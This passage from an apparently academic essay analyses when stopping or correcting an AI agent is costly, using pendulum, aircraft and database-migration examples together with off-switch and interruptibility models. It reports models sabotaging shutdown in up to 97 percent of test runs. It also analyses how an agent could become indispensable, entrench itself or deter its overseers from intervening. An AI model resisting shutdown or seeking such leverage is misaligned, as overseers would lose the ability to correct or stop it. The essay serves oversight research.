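If the takeover can be completed well within the time to failure, interrupting the agent does little harm. Otherwise, the interruption causes the harm that the failure would do.

People may skip the first step because they assume that stopping means doing nothing. Perez (2026) gives the example of a chemical plant in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems. Cutting the power abruptly can cause the explosion or gas release that the operators wanted to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. The EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act doesn't define one.

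### A falling pendulum

Take a one-meter pendulum with all of its mass, one kilogram, at the tip. Suppose that the motor goes limp when the agent is off, and that a lean of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, counts as failure. Disturbances grow at λ = √(9.81/1) ≈ 3.13 per second. If the pendulum starts at rest with a small lean θ₀, the linear approximation gives

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh(\lambda t), \qquad t_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{2\,\theta_{\text{fail}}}{\theta_0}$$

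The pendulum takes about 1.5 seconds to pass 0.5 radians if it starts at 0.01 radians, and about 2.2 seconds if it starts at 0.001 radians. Each tenfold improvement in balancing precision therefore adds only about 0.7 seconds. Using the full equation of motion changes these times by only about 0.002 seconds. Starting speed matters more. If the pendulum is already falling at 0.03 radians per second when the pause begins, the time from 0.01 radians drops from 1.5 seconds to 1.3.

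A backup controller has to act well before the failure. With a motor limited to 1 newton-meter, the limit Tiomkin and colleagues used, it could hold this pendulum still at a lean of up to 0.10 radians. A falling pendulum is harder to recover because the motor also has to stop its motion. In the linear approximation, the motor can recover it only while the lean, plus the angular velocity divided by λ, is less than 0.10 radians.

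| Lean at the pause (radians) | Passes 0.5 radians after | Motor can no longer recover it after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.47 s | 0.74 s |
| 0.001 | 2.21 s | 1.48 s |

In the first case, the backup can recover the system during only half of the time to failure. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, lists the general property as a basic fact of control engineering: a controlled system with unstable parts is only locally stable, so the controller can't recover it from every state. A fair comparison is therefore between the takeover time and the time until recovery becomes impossible.

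### Aircraft that depend on computers

The X-29, an experimental jet flown from 1984 to 1992, was unstable by design. A conventional aircraft gets its stability from a downward force on the tail, which adds drag. The X-29's designers avoided some of that drag by accepting an unstable airframe and having computers steady it with up to 40 corrections per second (NASA, 2021).

Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* gives growth rates between 1.5 and 5.2 per second for models of the X-29 at three flight conditions. At the highest rate, a disturbance doubles every 0.13 seconds. It grows by about 14 percent between corrections, and would become 13 times larger after half a second without them. The X-59, a newer NASA aircraft for quiet supersonic flight, has a worst-case rate of about 3.1 per second, almost the same as the one-meter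 pendulum's.

Stein calls the controllers of such systems "operationally critical". A test pilot can't switch off the X-29's computers in flight to see whether they are behaving properly. Leaving them on doesn't guarantee safety either. In 1989 a prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing, though the pilot survived, and Stein attributes the crash partly to the control system. The safe way to stop such a computer is to land first, and the overseer needs the computer's help to land.

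### A database migration

If an overseer pauses a software agent halfway through moving ten million customer records into a new database, the result depends on how the agent organized the work.

If the agent runs the whole database migration as one transaction, the database can undo it when the agent disconnects, and the work done so far is lost. If the agent copies records in batches while the old database stays in use and unchanged, interrupting it leaves a half-filled copy that nobody relies on yet and that will be the same a week later. But if customers' changes already go to both databases and the agent was keeping the two consistent, their records start to differ as soon as it stops, and the errors can multiply if other programs copy them.

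Only the last case resembles true instability. In the others, the system depends on unfinished work, and interrupting that work can still be expensive. For example, a shop that has closed its website during the migration loses sales every hour, but the loss grows steadily, and the database is no harder to repair after a day than after an hour. A migration also ends, whereas a balanced pendulum needs corrections for as long as it stays up. Before it ends, a migration usually reaches points where a pause does little harm, such as the end of a batch, and an overseer can often wait for one.

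Recent guidance on stopping software agents mostly concerns unfinished work. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, describes a safe pause in which the agent stops making changes, holds or cancels queued operations, saves a checkpoint, reports its status, and waits for permission to resume. This suits the migration in batches. It could do harm in an unstable state, where the agent must keep making corrections to keep the system safe. The test would count those corrections as unsafe because they change the system's state.

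Perez notes that a halted agent also leaves scheduled tasks and sent instructions behind, and that a clean stop has to deal with each of them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking every process that an agent has started or delegated to other agents, and preparing a safe way to resume in case the interruption proves unwarranted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further. It defines interruptibility as the ability to safely pause, redirect, stop *and reverse* an agent's actions, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. None of these proposals includes a measurement of time to failure.

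### Cost to the overseer and incentive for the agent

The cost of an interruption is the harm that follows, judged by the overseer's values. It is separate from the agent's incentive to avoid interruption, which is how much a pause would set back the agent's own objective. An X-29 computer had no objective and could not resist being switched off, but switching off all the controllers in flight would have meant losing the aircraft. A chess program might have a strong incentive to stay on even though stopping it would harm nobody.

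Most experiments have measured how often models resist shutdown, not what it costs to interrupt them. Perez reviews tests by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. In a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16 percent of the time. The models in the first tests were protecting unfinished work, so we can't infer from those results how agents in unstable states would behave.

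People sometimes cite two well-known theoretical results as solutions to the off-switch problem in general, but both address only the agent's incentive to resist interruption, not the cost of interrupting it.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. A robot that learns from these interruptions comes to prefer staying inside, although nobody wanted to teach it that. An agent could learn to disable its off switch by the same process.

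Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behavior, not as part of the world it learns about. In state *s*, an interruptible agent chooses action *a* with probability

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here *I(s)* determines whether an interruption should start in state *s*, and θ caps the probability of interruption. The cap rises toward 1 during training, so that early interruptions don't prevent the agent from exploring. The agent's own policy is π, and πᴵᴺᵀ is the policy it follows while interrupted. The agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to act optimally for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again.

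Whether interruptions bias what an agent learns depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available in the next state, even if an interruption forced a different one, so interruptions don't bias it. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually took, so interruptions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the agent's behavior directly, are not safely interruptible in their standard form, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

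The guarantee holds for any interruption policy, whether it makes the agent step back from a cliff, stops all motion, or lets the pendulum fall. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state, so it excludes permanent damage.

Safe interruptibility could make unstable states more attractive. In an example by Orseau and Armstrong, an agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step. It can also earn 1 per step by moving back and forth to a second state, but an interruption there forces an action that earns nothing. With a discount rate of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 if there are no interruptions. Once the chance of an interruption in the second state reaches one half, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account then stays, while a safely interruptible agent ignores them and still moves.

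If the second state is a pendulum balanced upright and the zero stands for a fall, the safely interruptible agent moves to a state where a pause does harm, because it has learned to ignore pauses. This application is an inference, but Orseau and Armstrong recognize the limit. They want agents to prepare their current tasks for scheduled interruptions so that stopping does little damage, and they say this may require "a completely different solution".

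### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that can carry out a plan without asking, switch itself off, or let a person decide. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it isn't sure how good the plan is. If the person is reasonably rational, the robot has an incentive to let the person decide, because the person will stop a bad plan and allow a good one.

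Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8, and the person knows which. Acting without asking is worth 1 on average. If switching off is worth 0, letting the person decide is worth 5 on average. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states the assumption that switching off is worth exactly zero, which means that an inactive robot does no harm. That isn't true if the robot is holding something up. The table shows how the example changes when switching off is worth less than zero.

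| Value of switching off | Acting without asking | Letting the person decide | The same, if the person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| −5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| −20 | 1 | 1.0 | −1.1 |

If a fall is worth −20, a rational person never uses the switch, because even the bad plan is better, so the robot gains nothing by asking. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot does better by acting without asking, even though it has exactly the same goals as the person. An unstable state can therefore give even a well-meaning agent a reason to avoid oversight. It may also make human mistakes more likely, because a person with one second to decide will probably err more often than one with an hour.

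*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that has to learn a person's preferences from their signals. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If the person is only partly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences, but that uncertainty isn't sufficient. The robot in the bottom row of the table is uncertain and still does better by acting alone.

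### Is override a cost for almost any goal?

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that human override lowers the expected success of almost any goal. Write *X*\* for the success the agent would expect if nobody ever intervened, *v* for the probability of an intervention, and *L* for the expected loss if one happens. The agent then expects

$$X^* - vL$$

If *L* is positive and everything else is equal, a lower *v* is always better for the agent, whatever its goal. The argument covers goals that take time to achieve and don't, by definition, require human welfare. An agent whose goal is to keep people well has a reason not to harm them, but Clark argues that it may still have a reason to manage the few people who control the off switch.

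The conclusion also depends heavily on the agent seeing no corrective value in interventions. An agent that expects its overseers to catch some of its mistakes can be better off with interventions, even if it is certain about its goal. Clark accepts this, calls the claim "nearly analytic" once its conditions are met, and says that it establishes the sign of the effect but not a policy. Researchers disagree about how many real agents would treat their goals as this settled. The argument is therefore a good reason to build agents that value correction, but it can't be used to predict how often agents will resist intervention.

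Clark also asks when an agent would benefit from acting on the incentive. The agent could comply, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or try to remove them. Each alternative to compliance takes effort, might fail, and might provoke the intervention the agent wants to avoid.

Clark doesn't discuss unstable states, but the formula applies to them. Suppose *v* is 10 percent and *L* is 20, for an expected loss of 2, and that moving to an unstable state raises *L* to 60. If overseers intervene on a fixed schedule, *v* stays the same and the expected loss rises to 6, so the agent has a reason to avoid that state. But if the harm of stopping the agent there makes overseers reluctant and *v* falls to 2 percent, the expected loss falls to 1.2 and the agent is better off in the unstable state. The agent would benefit from this form of indispensability whether or not it planned to.

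### When a costly stop deters the overseer

An overseer may hesitate to stop an agent even if the agent has no incentive to resist. Suppose that letting a misbehaving agent continue would do 100 units of harm, while stopping it would do 1 unit of harm whether or not it is misbehaving. The overseer should stop it if the chance of misbehavior is above 1 percent. If stopping it would do 20 units of harm because something it is balancing would fall, the threshold rises to 20 percent. An agent that balances a pendulum only to keep its options open raises this threshold as a side effect. A developer who tests only for resistance to shutdown would not notice this, because the agent never resists.

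Perez describes a similar case that doesn't involve AI. The emergency button on an escalator stops it abruptly, which can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority avoided publicizing its buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and cause falls. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The danger of stopping an escalator needlessly had made it less likely that someone would stop it in an emergency, even though an escalator can't resist being stopped.

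People also fail to use stops for other reasons. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. In a study of 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, Perez found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent. Where a stop had been possible in principle, Perez mostly attributed its absence to a lack of legal authority or technical capacity, so the 80 percent figure doesn't show that the consequences of stopping deterred people.

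### Fallback controllers

Engineers can remove much of the problem by changing the null action. When the overseer pauses the agent, a simpler program can take over and hold the pendulum up or lower it gently, instead of the motor going limp. This stops the agent's decisions without removing the control that provides stability. Each of the X-29's three digital flight computers had an analog backup, and if one digital computer failed, the other two took over. Chemical plants have automatic shutdown systems, many of which move the process toward a safe state if power is lost. For the migration, the fallback could be a tested script that restores the old database.

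If the overseer has a good fallback, pausing an agent in an unstable state does little harm, so little deters the overseer from doing it. In the off-switch game, a good fallback moves the agent from the bottom row of the table toward the top. Clark likewise lists substitutes as the main risk for an agent that relies on being indispensable.

But a fallback faces the same instability as the agent. For the X-29 at its most unstable modeled condition, Grauer lists growth rates of 5.1 per second under digital control and 5.2 under the analog backup. The digital system's corrections could weaken by 54 percent before the aircraft became uncontrollable, and the backup's by 39 percent, although the backup did better on a broader measure of robustness. The fallback also has to take over before the point of no return, which came at 0.74 seconds in the first pendulum case, and its reaction delay uses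 up part of that time.

The fallback also has to fit the agent's state. The X-29's engineers knew the aircraft's dynamics and the range of speeds and altitudes at which it would fly. An option-preserving agent in a richer environment might find an unstable state that nobody anticipated, and there may be no fallback for it. Developers could train the agent to avoid states that would turn out badly after a pause, but this works only if their simulation includes the right null action. Software agents often lack even the basic protection of a way to roll back their actions, according to a survey cited by Perez.

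A capable agent or an attacker might also tamper with the fallback. In 2017, investigators found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. The Singapore Consensus therefore recommends that override mechanisms operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent be unable to change them.

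Finally, a fallback that only holds the pendulum up is itself hard to switch off, since pausing it would let the pendulum fall. The fallback needs a way to reach a stable state, such as lowering the pendulum, landing the aircraft or completing the rollback.

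## Predicting and correcting an agent in an unstable state

An overseer who doesn't want to switch an agent off may still want to predict or correct its behavior. An unstable state can make both harder, but not always. An agent that is only keeping its balance is very predictable. The sensitivity that makes an agent's state hard to control from outside can also allow a small, well-timed correction to have a large effect.

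### Empowerment as the value of knowing the plan

The mutual information in the definition of empowerment is how much an observer learns, on average, about the agent's future state from hearing its plan in advance. Empowerment is the maximum of this amount over all the ways the agent could choose among its plans. If an agent can reach 8 states in a deterministic world, an observer learns at most 3 bits on average from hearing its plan.

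That reading assumes the observer knows how likely the agent is to choose each plan, but a similar guarantee holds for an observer who doesn't. *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (2021) defines redundancy as the number of extra bits needed to encode data when a parameter is unknown rather than known. Here the parameter is the agent's plan and the data is the state it ends up in. Gallager and Ryabko proved that the smallest worst-case redundancy equals the channel capacity, a result that *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) calls classical. So with one particular forecast, the average number of extra bits the observer needs never exceeds the agent's empowerment, whichever plan the agent has chosen. No other forecast guarantees a lower limit. This optimal forecast is the distribution *q* that Ji, Levine and colleagues placed at the center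 of the agent's possible futures.

### Predictable until it moves

An agent that balances could use its options less predictably than it does. Once the pendulum of Tiomkin and colleagues was upright, the agent needed only tiny torques to keep it there, and an observer could have forecast the pendulum's position a minute ahead without knowing the torques.

Suppose an agent can reach 8 states, including the one it is in. It stays put 99 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. An observer who knows these probabilities gains only 0.11 bits of information on average from hearing the agent's plan, although the agent's empowerment is still 3 bits. But when the agent does move, it goes to a state the observer had given a probability of 1 in 700. The cautious forecast from the redundancy theorem gives every state a probability of 1 in 8, which makes a move much less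 surprising but predicts poorly while the agent stays put.

An observer who judges such an agent by its past behavior will therefore underestimate how unpredictable it can become. That behavior comes from a period when the agent was keeping its options open, so predictions based on it fail when the agent starts using those options, for example because someone has given it a goal. I infer this from the formula, as none of the pendulum experiments measured how well an observer could predict the agent.

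### Errors in measuring the starting state

A forecast can fail because the observer doesn't know the agent's plan. But even an observer who knows the plan may have measured the starting state imprecisely, and in an unstable system that error grows.

The one-dimensional system from earlier shows the two effects separately. The agent follows a script for 10 steps with a total action variance of 1, and there is no process noise. The table gives the standard deviation of the error in a forecast of the final reading. This error can't be less than 1, because the reading contains observation noise.

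| What the observer knows | Stable (*m* = 0.8) | Unstable (*m* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact starting state and the script | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The exact starting state only | 1.9 | 9.3 |
| The script, and the starting state with a typical error of 1 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Only the starting state, with a typical error of 1 | 1.9 | 11.1 |

In the stable system, the initial error fades and only ignorance of the script matters. In the unstable system, both matter, and fixing one helps less while the other remains. Knowing the script provides 3.21 bits to an observer who knows exactly where the system started, but only 0.83 bits to one with the imprecise measurement. That is slightly less than the 0.95 bits it provides in the stable system.

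The two kinds of ignorance have different remedies. An agent that reports its plans honestly, or a tool that reads them from its internal workings, reduces the first. Better sensors reduce the second, but the forecast lengthens slowly as precision improves. If errors grow by a factor of 1.2 at each step, a sensor ten times as precise extends the forecast by only about 13 steps.

But most agents that hold an unstable state don't follow a script. If the agent in the example pushes back at every step with 0.7 times the current displacement, the growth factor falls from 1.2 to 0.5, and an initial error shrinks to about a thousandth of its size in 10 steps. An observer who knows this rule can forecast the final state about as well as the sensor allows, even without a good measurement of the starting state. The individual corrections remain hard to predict because they respond to disturbances the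 observer may not see, but the forecast doesn't need them. Knowing the agent's target and how it reacts is therefore more useful than having a list of its intended actions.

If the agent pauses, its corrections stop and measurement errors grow again. For a one-meter pendulum at rest near the top, an error of 0.001 radians in the measured lean becomes about 0.26 radians after two seconds. An observer who measured the lean as zero can't tell which way the pendulum will fall.

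### How much information a controller needs

Correcting an agent is harder than predicting it, because the overseer has to receive information and act on it in time. A result from control engineering called the data-rate theorem gives the minimum amount of information. Nair and Evans, and Tatikonda and Mitter, proved well-known versions in the early 2000s. A controller can stabilize a linear system only if it receives more than a certain number of bits per step:

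$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

Each *λ*ᵢ is an eigenvalue of the system, a growth factor per step like *m* in the one-dimensional example. It is not a Lyapunov exponent, which is the logarithm of such a factor. The sum includes only the unstable directions because disturbances in the others die away on their own.

The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose the controller knows that the state lies in some interval. After one step with a growth factor of 1.2, the interval is 20 percent wider. The controller can shift the interval by acting, but only new information makes it narrower, and a message of *R* bits can shrink it by a factor of at most 2^*R*. To narrow the interval over time, the controller therefore needs more than log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26, bits per step. A yes-or-no answer can halve the interval, so one answer every three steps is enough, because the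 interval grows by a factor of 1.73 in that time, but one every four steps is not, because it then grows by a factor of 2.07.

A forecast loses 0.26 bits of precision per step. As noted earlier, each additional step adds the same amount to the agent's empowerment in this system when there is no process noise. In an unstable state, the agent therefore gains options at the same rate as whoever has to control that state needs information.

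*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes a matching result for nonlinear systems, in which the minimum rate for holding the system at an equilibrium is the same sum, calculated from the linear approximation there. A one-meter pendulum requires about 4.5 bits per second. Stein puts the X-29's growth rate as high as 6 per second in some flight conditions, which would require about 8.7 bits per second. Any digital connection can carry far more than that, so the minimum rate rarely limits an automated overseer.

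A person may not be able to supply information at the required rate. Someone who approves or rejects one action per minute supplies at most one bit per minute, which is enough only if disturbances take more than a minute to double. The theorem gives only the minimum rate for keeping errors bounded, and keeping them small takes more. The bits also have to be about the unstable direction, so a long status report on other matters doesn't count.

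Whoever balances the system has to meet this requirement. If the agent balances it and the overseer only tells the agent where to go, the overseer can send much less. An overseer who stops trusting the agent and takes over has to meet the full requirement.

### What a delay costs

Information that arrives late is worth less, because the system has moved in the meantime. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, give a limit that applies to a person balancing a stick on one hand. If disturbances grow at a rate *p* and the controller responds after a delay *τ*, then

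$$\max_{\omega} |T(i\omega)| \ge e^{p\tau}$$

The complementary sensitivity *T* describes how far the stick moves per unit of measurement error at each frequency *ω*. A peak of 5 means that, at the worst frequency, an error of one millimeter in what the person sees produces five millimeters of motion.

The proof is short. Any controller that stabilizes the stick must make *T* equal to exactly 1 for a signal that grows at the stick's own rate *p*. The delay reduces such a signal by a factor of e^(*pτ*), so the rest of the feedback loop must make up for that factor. A theorem about stable responses then implies that the peak of *T* at ordinary frequencies is at least this factor. The argument holds for any linear controller, however it makes its decisions, so a more intelligent overseer with the same delay faces the same limit.

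For a one-meter pendulum, with *p* = 3.13 per second, the minimum peak rises quickly with the delay.

| Delay (seconds) | Smallest possible peak |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 23 |
| 2 | about 520 |

Leong and Doyle use 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay for this task. An overseer who needs one second to respond can tolerate much less measurement error. With the weak motor from the previous section, which can't recover a lean of more than 0.10 radians, an error of about a quarter of a degree at the worst frequency would be enough to make this slower overseer lose the pendulum.

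What the overseer looks at also matters. If a person watches a point low on the stick, the stick can swing while that point appears to stand still. Leong and Doyle show that this multiplies the minimum peak by a further factor that depends on how far the point is below the stick's effective center. By their formula, for a stick with an effective length of one meter and a delay of 0.3 seconds, looking halfway up raises the minimum from 2.6 to about 16. Halving the stick's length while watching the effective center raises it only to about 3.9. Readers can try this with an extendable pointer and a cap that blocks their view of the tip.

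A controller can't avoid amplifying disturbances altogether, since reducing the amplification at some frequencies increases it at others. Leong and Doyle compare this to a waterbed, which rises on one side when someone pushes down on the other. The oscillations grow as the task gets harder. An overseer who corrects an unstable system using old information will tend to overcorrect, first in one direction and then in the other.

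Stein describes a related conservation law, which the engineer Hendrik Bode discovered. It concerns the sensitivity *S*, the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of disturbances at each frequency:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i p_i$$

The sum covers the growth rates of all the unstable directions. Feedback helps where *S* is less than 1 and makes things worse where it is greater than 1. For a stable system the right-hand side is zero, so the improvements and deteriorations balance. For an unstable system, the deteriorations always outweigh the improvements. Stein compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

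The designer also has only a limited range of frequencies over which to spread the increased sensitivity to disturbances, because every real controller becomes unreliable above some frequency. Stein's rule of thumb is that this limit, in radians per second, should be at least ten times the system's growth rate. He estimates that a person's limit is 10 to 15, which is only three to five times the growth rate of a one-meter stick. For the X-29, the ratio was less than seven. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met the military's usual stability margins, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption.

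### Why small corrections can go a long way

An unstable system amplifies deliberate corrections as well as mistakes. Physicists have used this amplification since the 1990s to steer chaotic systems, which are unstable almost everywhere. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that small adjustments to one parameter can turn a chaotic motion into any of a large number of regular ones. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992), in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, used small perturbations to bring an experimental system quickly to a chosen state. In one case in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), small perturbations cut the time needed to reach the neighborhood of the target from about 10 billion units to about 10.

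The one-dimensional system shows how large the saving can be. The table gives the smallest effort (the sum of the squared actions) that moves the final state one unit from where it would otherwise have been.

| Growth factor *m* | Effort over 10 steps | Effort over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (stable) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 (neutral) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 (unstable) | 0.012 | 0.0003 |

These figures are 1/*G*, where *G* is the quantity that determined the agent's empowerment earlier. A larger *G* therefore gives the agent more options and also makes the system easier to move for anyone else whose actions enter it in the same way. Linear networks show the same contrast. In an unstable network, the minimum energy for reaching a new state falls exponentially toward zero as the controller allows more time, in proportion to e^(−2*λt*), according to *The optimal trajectory to control complex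 networks* (2018). Around a stable equilibrium, it levels off at a fixed amount, which *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) describes as an energy barrier that the controller must overcome however much time it allows.

Instability reduces the energy needed to move the system away from equilibrium, but not the energy needed to bring it back. *Controlling complex networks* (2012) calculates the least energy needed to return a linear network to equilibrium. If at least one direction is stable, this minimum falls exponentially toward zero as the controller allows more time, because displacements in that direction die away on their own. If every direction is unstable, the minimum levels off at a fixed amount. Instability doesn't reduce the force needed to hold the system in a new place either. Keeping the state one unit from equilibrium takes a force of 0.2 at every step whether *m*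 is 0.8 or 1.2, although the two cases require pushing in opposite directions.

A more serious qualification is that an agent holding an unstable state may treat an overseer's push as one more disturbance and correct it. With the reaction rule above, which lowers the growth factor to 0.5, the overseer's effort over 10 steps rises from 0.012 to 0.75, twice what the naturally stable system requires. The overseer benefits from the instability only if the agent stops correcting or cooperates, for example by accepting a new target.

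An overseer can still overcome a weak agent by pushing the pendulum past the point where the motor can recover it, after which gravity pulls it down. This is an easy way to get the agent out of the unstable state, but a poor way to move it to a particular new one.

### Entrenchment

By contrast, pausing an agent in a stable state does little harm, but it also changes nothing. Any change has to overcome the forces that keep the state in place. The weak motor needed about 13 seconds to raise the pendulum from its stable hanging position, but the pendulum falls back within a few seconds once the motor stops applying force.

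Entrenchment may be the more common problem in software, although this is an inference. If an agent has permanent accounts and copies of its files on many machines, an overseer can safely pause it and take weeks to decide what to do, but then has to find and remove every account and copy. If the agent had relied on a login that expires, a pause would have removed its access automatically.

A state that lasts without the agent's help can also last when the overseer wants to change it. An overseer who prefers agents in stable states because they are safe to pause should therefore also ask how hard those states are to reverse.

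### Experiments with several agents

Most empowerment experiments involve a single agent, so they can't show what happens when two parties try to control the same system. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear calculation to groups. It treats each agent's actions as a signal to that agent's own future state, and the other agents' actions as noise. The method divides each agent's power budget by water-filling, with the others' choices held fixed, and repeats this for each agent in turn until none can gain by changing its own division. Each agent then takes a step that increases either its own empowerment (the egoistic objective) or another agent's (the altruistic objective).

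In the first experiment, two pendulums hung side by side, each with its own motor, and an elastic tendon connected their tips. Each agent counted only its own pendulum's angle as an outcome and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. The researchers varied the maximum torque of both motors and recorded which pendulums ended within one radian (about 57 degrees) of upright, a generous definition of "up".

When both agents were selfish and one was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to raise its pendulum and hold it up, restricting the weaker agent through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both pendulums could reach the top together, but each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent had in the unequal case. When the maximum torque was below about 0.5, neither pendulum reached the top.

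The researchers then made the right-hand agent altruistic, so that it tried to increase the left-hand agent's empowerment. The left-hand pendulum now reached the top over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it could not have done so alone. The stronger the helper was, the weaker the agent it could help.

The selfish result would be a warning if one of the two agents were an overseer. The stronger agent restricted the weaker one only as a side effect of keeping its own options open, and the weaker one could not undo this. But neither agent in the experiment gave or received instructions, so the comparison with oversight is an inference.

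The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed on a surface without edges. In the standard model, each agent gradually turns toward the average direction of its neighbors, so they soon all move the same way. Shah and colleagues kept this rule but also gave each agent some control over how it turned, and measured its empowerment by its influence over its own heading. When the agents did not seek empowerment, the flock's order parameter, which is 1 when all headings agree and 0 when they cancel out, rose to nearly 1, and their average empowerment fell steadily. With selfish agents, the order parameter stayed near 0 and average empowerment remained much higher.

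The selfish agents stayed together in a band made up of two streams moving in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues interpret this as resistance to consensus, because an agent surrounded by others with the same heading has little control over its own. An overseer who wanted the whole flock to move in one direction would be working against the agents' objective.

However, the result depends on what the agents count. Shah and colleagues contrast it with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents maximized the number of different views they could have in the future. Those agents stayed together and aligned with one another.

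In a third test, 99 agents tried to maximize the empowerment of a single selfish leader. The leader's empowerment rose. The 99 agents aligned with one another and the leader moved in the opposite direction. They gave up their own freedom of direction so that the leader could differ from them.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that states with high empowerment are "uniquely ready to be steered toward external goals", and that a designer could therefore first let a group maximize its empowerment and then direct it with small signals. They compare this to ants carrying a load together, where one ant that briefly knows the way can redirect the group. Their main evidence from the simulations is the altruistic pendulum, which helped its partner reach a state that the partner could not reach alone.

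The hypothesis agrees with the effort calculation above, but the experiments did not test it. They gave the flock no external goal and did not compare how easily split and aligned flocks could be turned. The paper's measurements also suggest that a signal to one agent would not travel far, because influence between agents was about 700 times weaker in the second-closest of four distance bands than in the closest. Steering a group through one member may work for ants holding the same load but fail in a flock whose members affect only their neighbors. Building a controller that first increases empowerment and then steers is future work.

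### Which overseers can correct such an agent

A person can be fast enough to oversee some unstable systems and far too slow for others, depending on how the delay compares with the time a disturbance takes to double. The limit e^(*pτ*) equals 2 raised to the number of doubling times in the delay. For the database errors that doubled every hour, a ten-minute delay gives a minimum peak of about 1.12. A day's delay gives about 17 million, so in practice the overseer can't stabilize the system.

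People also tend to get slower and less attentive as they have more decisions to make. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation. Reviewers who face many approval requests from fast agents come to trust the outputs too much and approve them by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills to judge the outputs. This can happen long before a failure makes the problem visible.

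A slow overseer can still direct an agent that does the fast balancing, much as the X-29's pilot steered an aircraft that its computers kept stable. The instructions have to be modest, because large ones can push the system out of control. In simulations of the X-29 that Stein describes, the aircraft responded to small commands but overshot by about 100 percent. Slightly larger commands drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and commands a little larger than that sent the aircraft out of control. This arrangement also assumes that the agent follows instructions. If the agent's behavior needs correcting, the overseer needs a fallback controller fast enough to take over the balancing.

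Strength matters most when the agent resists or when the system is already far from equilibrium. The 1986 Chernobyl accident, in Stein's simplified account, is an example of the second case. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. The operators had disabled several automatic shutdown circuits and withdrawn nearly all the control rods. When the power began to rise, the control system inserted all three available banks of rods at full speed, but they were too weak and too slow, and the power reached an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity. Stein puts the growth rate at 1.5 to 2 per second, similar to that of a ten-foot broomstick tipping over. People can balance many faster-falling sticks by hand, so the controller failed mainly because it lacked strength. Stein adds that an automatic shutdown could still have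 saved the plant at a late stage if the operators had left the circuits on.

A weak overseer can do well if the agent cooperates, since small inputs then have large effects. If the agent resists, the overseer has to overpower it, and the linked pendulums suggest that the weaker party may end up constrained instead. In an entrenched state, by contrast, strength matters more than speed, because a slow overseer loses little by waiting, but one too weak to overcome the barrier may never succeed.

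An overseer needs a recent measurement of the unstable part's state to take over from the agent, and needs to know the agent's goal to predict what it will do if left alone. An overseer who knows only the goal can predict that the system will stay balanced but can't safely replace the agent. One who has good sensors but doesn't know the goal may be able to take over but can't tell whether that is necessary. In a stable state, an overseer who has none of this information can often make a small change, see what happens and try again, but in an unstable state the error from a mistaken correction grows while the overseer waits to see its effect.

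## Testing an agent for fragility-seeking

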